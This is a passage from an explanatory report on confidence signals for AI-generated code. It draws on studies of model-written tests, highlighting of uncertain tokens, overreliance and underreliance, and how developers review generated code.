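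The researchers ran every test on both the buggy and the fixed version of the code. A test exposes the bug if it fails only on the buggy version, and asserts the bug if it fails only on the fixed one.

| What the model read | Tests that expose the bug | Tests that assert the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Buggy code | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.2% | 3.8% |
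| Description only | 4.5% | 2.7% |

A description that the model wrote from the buggy code helped only when the researchers then removed the code from the prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised the number of methods with at least one bug-exposing test from 45 to 86. Konstantinou and colleagues similarly found that adding the task description to the faulty code improved detection by only about two percentage points over the code alone. More capable models may not avoid the problem either. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 4.6% of the tests from models that reason before answering asserted the buggy behavior, compared with 2.9% for other models.

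The same problem affects confidence in individual assertions, the lines of a test that state the expected result. *Agent-Based Test Assertion Generation via Diverse Perspective Aggregation* (2026) describes AssertMate, a tool that averages the token probabilities of each candidate assertion and picks the one with the highest average. The average excludes the model's explanation, because including it could distort the average. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) instead has the model complete the same test many times and keeps the most common version. These methods can remove random errors, but a model that has read faulty code may be confident and consistent about the wrong result.

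Zhao and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-V3 had the buggy code in its prompt, it gave tests that assert the bug an average log probability of −1.21 per token, compared with −1.30 for tests that expose it. With the fixed code in the prompt, the order was reversed, with −1.31 for tests that assert the bug and −1.23 for tests that expose it. The differences are small, and the averages cover whole tests rather than just the assertions. Still, a tool that picked the most probable test would tend to favor tests that assert the bug when the code was buggy.

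### Choosing the next test

Another test is worth running only if its result could change what the developer does. Suppose a developer reviews any patch with less than a 75% chance of being correct, and a patch starts at 95%. If it fails tests that catch 80% of wrong patches, the chance drops to 54%, and the developer should review it. If it fails tests that catch only 30%, the chance is still 76%. The developer would skip the review whether these weaker tests passed or failed, so there is no reason to run them.

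The choice also depends on which faults the earlier tests could have missed. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 patches are correct. Suppose 25 of the wrong ones come from misreading the bug report and 15 contain a slip, such as a wrong index. The model's own tests catch 80% of the slips but none of the misreadings, so they catch 12 of the 40 wrong patches, or 30%. The tests pass 57 of the 60 correct patches, along with 25 misreadings and 3 slips.

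A second batch of similar tests would catch most of the remaining slips, but a pass would raise the chance of being correct only from 67% to 68%. Suppose instead that the person who reported the bug supplies one expected result that exposes 80% of the misreadings. A pass on that test would raise the chance to 87%, even if it caught no slips and wrongly failed 5% of correct patches. Multiplying the detection rates of several tests as if they were independent would hide this difference, because it would treat a pass on the second batch as evidence against faults that batch can't detect.

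Neither the number of tests nor their coverage (the share of the code they run) helps much with this choice. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, one prompting method made Claude Haiku 4.5 write almost twice as many tests, yet they caught fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Most sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines. In many cases, tests written from the description reached the faulty behavior less frequently than the others, but they were better at detecting that it was wrong. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise warns that coverage measured on buggy code doesn't necessarily indicate whether the tests will detect the bug.

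A team can make a model's tests more independent by having it write them in a fresh session, from the bug report alone. It can also run several candidate patches on the same inputs and look for an input that gives different results. The team can then ask the reporter which result is right, which tests the patches where the model was unsure. This fails if the model misread the report in the same way for every patch, so showing the reporter an ordinary example of the new behavior is still worthwhile.

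### When a model-written test fails

As with review findings, most test failures can be false alarms when most code is correct. If 20 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, the strong tests from the earlier example would catch 16 of them but also fail 49 of the 980 correct changes, so only about a quarter of the failures would indicate real faults.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tests that pass on the old code and fail on a proposed change. Such a test may fail because the change has a bug or because the author intended the new behavior. Meta scores each failure from −1 (almost certainly a false alarm) to 1 (almost certainly a bug) in three ways. The first uses the probability that a Llama model gives to its "yes" or "no", the second takes the median rating from several models, and the third uses hand-written rules.

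The scores agreed only weakly. The rank correlation between the two model-based scores was 0.26, and the rules correlated slightly negatively with the Llama score. Becker and colleagues think that the scores reflect different evidence. That is plausible, because for one of Meta's two test-writing methods, all three flagged likely bugs significantly more often in changes that reviewers had not accepted. But reviewers reject changes for many reasons, so this support is indirect.

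People then chose which failures to report. Of the 41 they took to engineers, 8 were real bugs, and 4 of those would have caused serious failures. Only about 20% of the reports were right, but the wrong ones were easy to dismiss. Meta described the changed behavior and asked whether it was intended, instead of showing the test, and engineers could answer within a few minutes. Under the earlier rule for posting review findings, cutting the time to check a report from 10 minutes to 2 lowers the required probability from 18% to 8% for a bug that would waste 80 minutes.

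Discarding the lowest-scoring failures reduced the human reviewing load by about 70%. The researchers report that more than 98% of the discarded failures were false alarms, but they acknowledge that nearly all failures were false alarms to begin with. They believe they lost no real bugs. However, if they discarded 420 of the 600 failures they studied (70%), the reported rate would still allow up to eight real bugs among them, the same number that engineers confirmed.

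## How developers read and use confidence signals

The calculations so far assume that developers check the code a signal marks as doubtful and skip the rest. In practice, developers may ignore the signal, misread it or trust it too much, so even an accurate signal may not improve their decisions.

### Appropriate reliance

A developer can accept or reject a piece of code, and the code can be correct or incorrect. That gives four outcomes.

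| | Developer accepts the code | Developer rejects the code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: the team loses useful work |
| Incorrect code | Overreliance: a fault gets through | Appropriate reliance |

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) use "overreliance" in code review to mean approving plausible code without enough scrutiny, and "underreliance" to mean rejecting a useful change despite good evidence for it.

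A confidence signal should do more than reduce overreliance, because a developer can avoid overreliance by rejecting everything. In the earlier example of 100 functions, 70 of them correct, a developer who accepts 90% of both the correct and the faulty ones makes 66 right decisions (63 correct functions accepted and 3 faulty ones rejected). If a general warning about AI code lowers both acceptance rates to 60%, the developer accepts 18 faulty functions instead of 27 but rejects 28 correct ones instead of 7, and right decisions fall to 54. If the developer instead accepts only the 60 functions that signal B rates at 0.9, 78 decisions are right. An experiment that uses only faulty code can't distinguish the warning from the useful signal.

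Overreliance seems to be worst where code is hardest to check. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labeling a revision as written by a person or an AI made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### An experiment with highlighted tokens

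In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested whether highlights help programmers correct generated code. They gave 30 programmers at a large US technology company three short Python tasks, each with a faulty solution from OpenAI's Codex model and a ten-minute limit. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to edit. The researchers randomized the task order and the type of highlighting for each task.

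To find the likely edits, the researchers had six other programmers per task correct the same solutions beforehand. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. They then set the probability cut-off at 0.694, so that both kinds of highlighting marked just over 200 characters across the three tasks.

| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
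| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Programmers who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting likely edits made programmers faster and their edits better targeted, while highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than highlighting nothing. There is strong evidence that programmers worked faster with likely-edit highlights than with low-probability highlights (p = 0.003), but only marginal evidence that they worked faster than with no highlights (p = 0.066). The number of tests passed did not differ significantly.

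Highlighting the tokens likely to be edited also raised the share of those tokens that programmers changed, from 47% without highlights to 65% with them. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 23% and 26%. Programmers seem to edit a highlighted token only when they also see something worth changing.

The two kinds of highlight differ because they measure different things. A token's probability is low wherever the model has several reasonable ways to continue, such as when it names a variable or starts a new statement. The likelihood of an edit depends on whether the code needs to change. In one task, the function had to write a number in base 7, and Codex's solution added an extra "0" to every answer. The likely-edit highlighting marked only that "0", while the low-probability highlighting marked correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`.

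The experiment tested likely-edit highlights under ideal conditions, because the researchers had already watched people correct the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected, and the line-level probes described earlier had a skill of only about 0.2 on GPT-4o's code. Even with this advantage, the highlights saved less than a minute per task, though the time limit probably hid some of the benefit. Every solution contained errors, so the experiment didn't test whether highlights would make programmers reject good code.

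The study also predates coding agents. The researchers collected the Codex solutions in June 2022, and 16 of the 30 programmers had never used AI code completion. Someone correcting a short function will probably read all of it anyway, while someone reviewing an agent's patch may have to choose which files to open. Highlights could help the reviewer more because there is more code to skip, but they could also do more harm if they miss a fault.

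Later tools try to make highlights on uncertain tokens more useful. *HiLDe* (2025) describes a VS Code extension that marks uncertain tokens in red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty. It takes into account whether alternative tokens would change what the code means, and it explains the alternatives. If the programmer picks one, the tool rewrites the code that follows. According to Koohestani and colleagues, this approach reduced vulnerabilities. Since the tool combines highlights, explanations and alternatives, the result doesn't show that highlights alone would have the same effect.

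### What developers prefer

In addition to testing recalibration at JetBrains, Koohestani and colleagues studied how developers would like to see a confidence signal. They began with 90-minute sketching sessions with three professional designers, who suggested traffic-light colors, numbers and highlights. The designers advised showing little by default and helping the developer decide what to do next.

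Five developers then gave 30-minute interviews. They preferred signals that appeared inside the editor and covered several lines at once. They felt that a score alone gave them too little to act on and wanted reasons for it. All five wanted to set the threshold themselves.

The researchers turned these ideas into two mock-ups for a survey of 153 professional developers. In one, a yellow mark appeared beside an automatic completion, and hovering over it showed a message suggesting a review. In the other, yellow highlighting marked lines of medium reliability in code the developer had asked the editor to generate. Both had a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. When developers had to choose, 76 preferred the highlighted lines and 55 the mark beside a completion, while 17 (11.5% of those counted) rejected both.

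The paper's conclusion that developers clearly prefer colored, non-numerical signals comes from the designers and the five interviews. The survey didn't test that preference, because both mock-ups used color and neither displayed a number. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* provides further support, because its 30 participants almost unanimously disliked a design with exact values.

Neither result shows that colors help developers find faults. The survey used still pictures, and respondents didn't have to decide whether to accept real code. The JetBrains scores also barely predicted acceptance, so developers would have learned very little from a yellow mark based on them, however much they liked the design. In the highlighting experiment, participants seemed to rank the tools mainly by how good the generated code was, even though the code depended on the task rather than the tool.

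In *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2024), Wang, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 17 developers at a large technology company about trust, then showed animated mock-ups to 12 others. The mock-ups included a confidence score for a whole solution, highlights on uncertain tokens, and a colored indicator of how familiar the model was with the language and libraries in a file.

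Participants mostly liked these signals. One planned to use the highlighted tokens to decide where to check the logic, and another would have expected less from the tool in an unfamiliar file. But one warned that a score might lead people to accept a suggestion without thinking or to reject a good one. The study couldn't measure either of these two kinds of inappropriate reliance because participants only imagined using the tools.

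The researchers also showed a dashboard with figures such as the share of suggestions a developer had accepted and the time saved. One participant expected to depend on the tool more after seeing how much time it saved. Such a dashboard could encourage overreliance, since a developer can reach a high acceptance rate by accepting most suggestions without reading them.

### Numbers, colors or words

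Colors may suit developers better than exact percentages because they are quicker to read. One participant in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* saw little difference between 80% and 90%, and another pointed out that any code that isn't 100% correct still needs debugging. Others had no time to interpret exact values while programming. Several preferred shades of color, which could show them where to look first in a long piece of code.

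A confidence score can also be ambiguous. A developer in Wang and colleagues' study noted that a solution rated at 20% might need changes to only five lines and still save time. If the 20% was the chance that the code would work unchanged, the developer was right to use the code as a starting point.

Numbers have an advantage over colors when developers need different thresholds. Suppose a tool marks every function below 0.8 in yellow. A developer whose threshold is 0.75 should check a function at 0.3 and skip one at 0.78, but both are yellow. Letting developers adjust the threshold, as the JetBrains interviewees wanted, solves this as long as one threshold suits all the code. It doesn't help with the earlier example of a payment function at 0.9 and a log-formatting function at 0.4. A developer following a color based only on confidence would check the logging code, which is less important.

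A team can check a numerical confidence score against outcomes, but it can't check a yellow mark this way until the tool defines what yellow means. Phrases such as "usually correct", which the review plugin uses for its high-scoring findings, also need a definition before a team can test them. Such phrases may still make people more careful. *HiLDe* cites research by Kim and colleagues in which expressions of uncertainty in ordinary language reduced overreliance on models' answers.

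But exact numbers imply more precision than most signals have. After recalibration with a general curve, the JetBrains scores were still off by about nine percentage points on average, so a difference between 81% and 84% would not be meaningful.

The best design is probably a color with an adjustable threshold, plus a stated frequency for anyone who wants it, such as "about 3 in 10 functions with this mark needed a fix". The color would be quick to read, and the team could check the frequency. This is a judgment based on the arguments, since neither *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* nor Koohestani and colleagues tested whether developers find more faults with numbers or with colors.

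### How people check generated code

How much a confidence signal can help also depends on how much of the code developers already read. It can mainly change where developers start if they read every line, but it could lead those who read almost nothing to faults they would otherwise miss.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who used AI coding assistants, most of them software engineers. Only 25.0% reported thoroughly reading every line of generated code before running it. Another 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. About half of those with at least eight years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with about one in nine of those with less.

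Nearly all respondents (99.1%) had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. One bug in years of work is enough to count, so this figure doesn't show how often it happens. Respondents who read code more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often ($\rho = -0.53$) and were less likely to relax their checks when an answer sounded confident ($\rho = -0.62$). But respondents described their own habits at one point in time, so the correlations don't prove that careful reading caused these differences. The sample came from professional networks and Facebook groups and may not represent developers elsewhere.

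Researchers who write code seem to rely even more on running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 written accounts from 2025, nearly all from people at US universities. Each described one task and how the person had checked the result. People ran the code in 52.8% of the 506 usable accounts and read it in 19.4%. Only about 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a colleague's review. The true figures may be higher because the analysts counted only checks that people explicitly described.

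People's confidence in their own checking was related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task themselves, but not reliably to the checks they reported. Tool designers therefore shouldn't assume that a developer who feels sure of a result has checked it well.

Professional reviewers say they are stricter with AI-authored pull requests than with human-authored ones. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about both kinds. For AI-authored changes, 61.1% said they required more evidence. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. Respondents were also more likely to accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for AI-authored changes (55.2% compared with 28.5%), and they relied less on test coverage.

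These answers don't match what He and colleagues observed at one company, where reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment as AI-authored code became common. The two groups are different, so both findings could be true. But reviewers who intend to be strict may not have time to be, and a survey of intentions wouldn't show that. If reviewers are as cautious as they say, underreliance deserves as much attention as overreliance, and a good signal could help by identifying changes that need less scrutiny.

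### Confidence scores in the review of agents' work

No controlled experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown developers confidence scores while they reviewed an agent's work. The closest is *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), which varied the explanations that came with an AI reviewer's recommendation.

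The 34 participants reviewed nine real pull requests to an open-source Python project, each with fewer than 55 changed lines. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one. For three of the pull requests, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw the reasons for it, and for the last three they saw detailed explanations linked to highlighted code as well as the recommendation and reasons.

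Participants' trust averaged 3.99 out of 5 with detailed explanations, 3.77 with reasons and 3.41 with the recommendation alone. Only the difference between detailed explanations and the recommendation alone was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But participants agreed with the AI most often, in 89% of cases, when they saw reasons without the extra detail. The researchers suggest that fuller explanations may prompt people to question the recommendation.

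That would be good if participants questioned mistaken recommendations and bad if they questioned correct ones, so agreement alone can't show whether reliance became more appropriate. A flaw in the random assignment also spread the task sets unevenly across the three conditions.

A tool can also help people review code without giving any assurance that the code is correct. *Rasoi* (2026) describes a tool that draws diagrams of the structural changes an agent has made. Ten of its 12 participants felt more confident in their own understanding of the system, while only two trusted the agent more. A review aid should have this effect if developers are to judge the code themselves, but this result reflects how participants felt, not how many faults they found.

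An experiment on confidence scores would need many more reviews than these studies had. Gao and colleagues' participants made 306 decisions. If 5% of highly rated patches were wrong, even 306 reviews of such patches would include only about 15 of wrong ones, too few to measure a modest change in how often reviewers catch errors. The experiment would also need a group that saw uninformative scores, to separate the effect of the information from the effect of a general reminder to be careful.

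### Does a high score stop people from reading?

Confidence signals are partly meant to let developers read less code, but a common objection is that people will stop reading when they see a high score and miss the rare confident errors. In the earlier example, a developer who reviews only the 40 functions that signal B marks as doubtful, instead of all 100, misses three more faults but saves 600 minutes of review. This saves time overall if each missed fault wastes 80 minutes, but not if each wastes more than 200.

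The objection is stronger when confident errors aren't rare. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that average token probabilities were typically above 0.90 for both correct and incorrect programs on two sets of Python exercises. On BigCodeBench, two of the models were more confident in their incorrect programs than in their correct ones.

Scores for whole pull requests can be just as uninformative. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026), 99.9% of AI-generated pull requests had a confidence score of 8, 9 or 10 out of 10. The share that might break existing code was 3.9% at a score of 8, 4.0% at 9 and 3.2% at 10. A reviewer who skipped every pull request rated 10 would skip 63% of them and miss 57% of the potentially breaking ones, which is hardly better than skipping the same number at random.

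There is less evidence on whether high confidence makes developers careless. Several participants in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* took a lack of highlights to mean the code was correct. In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass the tests but left a fault in an edge case. Three of the nine programmers with likely-edit highlights submitted code with this fault, about the same share as in the other groups, but they submitted it sooner.

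Programmers who saw the likely-edit highlights showed no sign of neglecting the unmarked code. They left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged, and a rough estimate from the experiment's averages is that programmers without highlights left about 87% of the same tokens unchanged. But the tasks were short and the programmers had tests to run, so this may not apply to reviewing a long patch.

An AI's confidence may also affect people's judgment in ways they don't notice. Koohestani and colleagues cite research in which people's self-confidence moved toward the AI's confidence, sometimes even after they had stopped working with it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) found that average trust rose among 71 students who used GitHub Copilot for ten days, although many also came to feel that it needed a competent programmer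 to check its work. Some of the students may have started out too skeptical, so their rising trust isn't necessarily complacency.

A team can audit a random sample of its high-confidence code and use the results to recalibrate the signal. But audits catch few individual faults. If the team audits six of signal B's 60 confident functions, those six contain 0.6 faults on average, and the reviewers catch half of them. Five or six faults usually remain in the full group. Audits are more useful for vetting the signal, because they can reveal that code marked "90% correct" is now correct only 70% of the time. This statistical benefit doesn't depend on whether audits make developers read more carefully, which neither Gao and colleagues nor the highlighting experiment tested.

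**Showing only doubtful places.** A tool can mark only the code that needs attention, as a spell checker does, so that it never displays a high score. Participants in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* preferred this, and the highlighting experiment gives it some support, since likely-edit highlights directed programmers to code that needed fixing. But people can read an unmarked line as safe. One participant would "just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". Such a tool should make clear that unmarked code isn't necessarily correct, especially since it can't highlight code that is missing.

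A tool can hide its confidence score until the developer has given an opinion. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they see the AI's answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. Forcing functions reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, while explanations didn't reduce it. This is the best experimental evidence for any of the three replies, but it wasn't about code.

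According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. This is another reason not to choose a design by preference alone, but annoyance matters if it leads developers to bypass the tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required field, and that an extra step can leave less time for thought if the deadline stays the same.

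Asking developers for their own judgment before showing them the confidence score also requires them to read the code, so it can't help with code the team has decided to skip. It makes the most sense for changes that someone has to review anyway, such as those that affect payments or security. The developer could record a verdict and the main risk, then see the score and take a second look if the verdict and score conflict.
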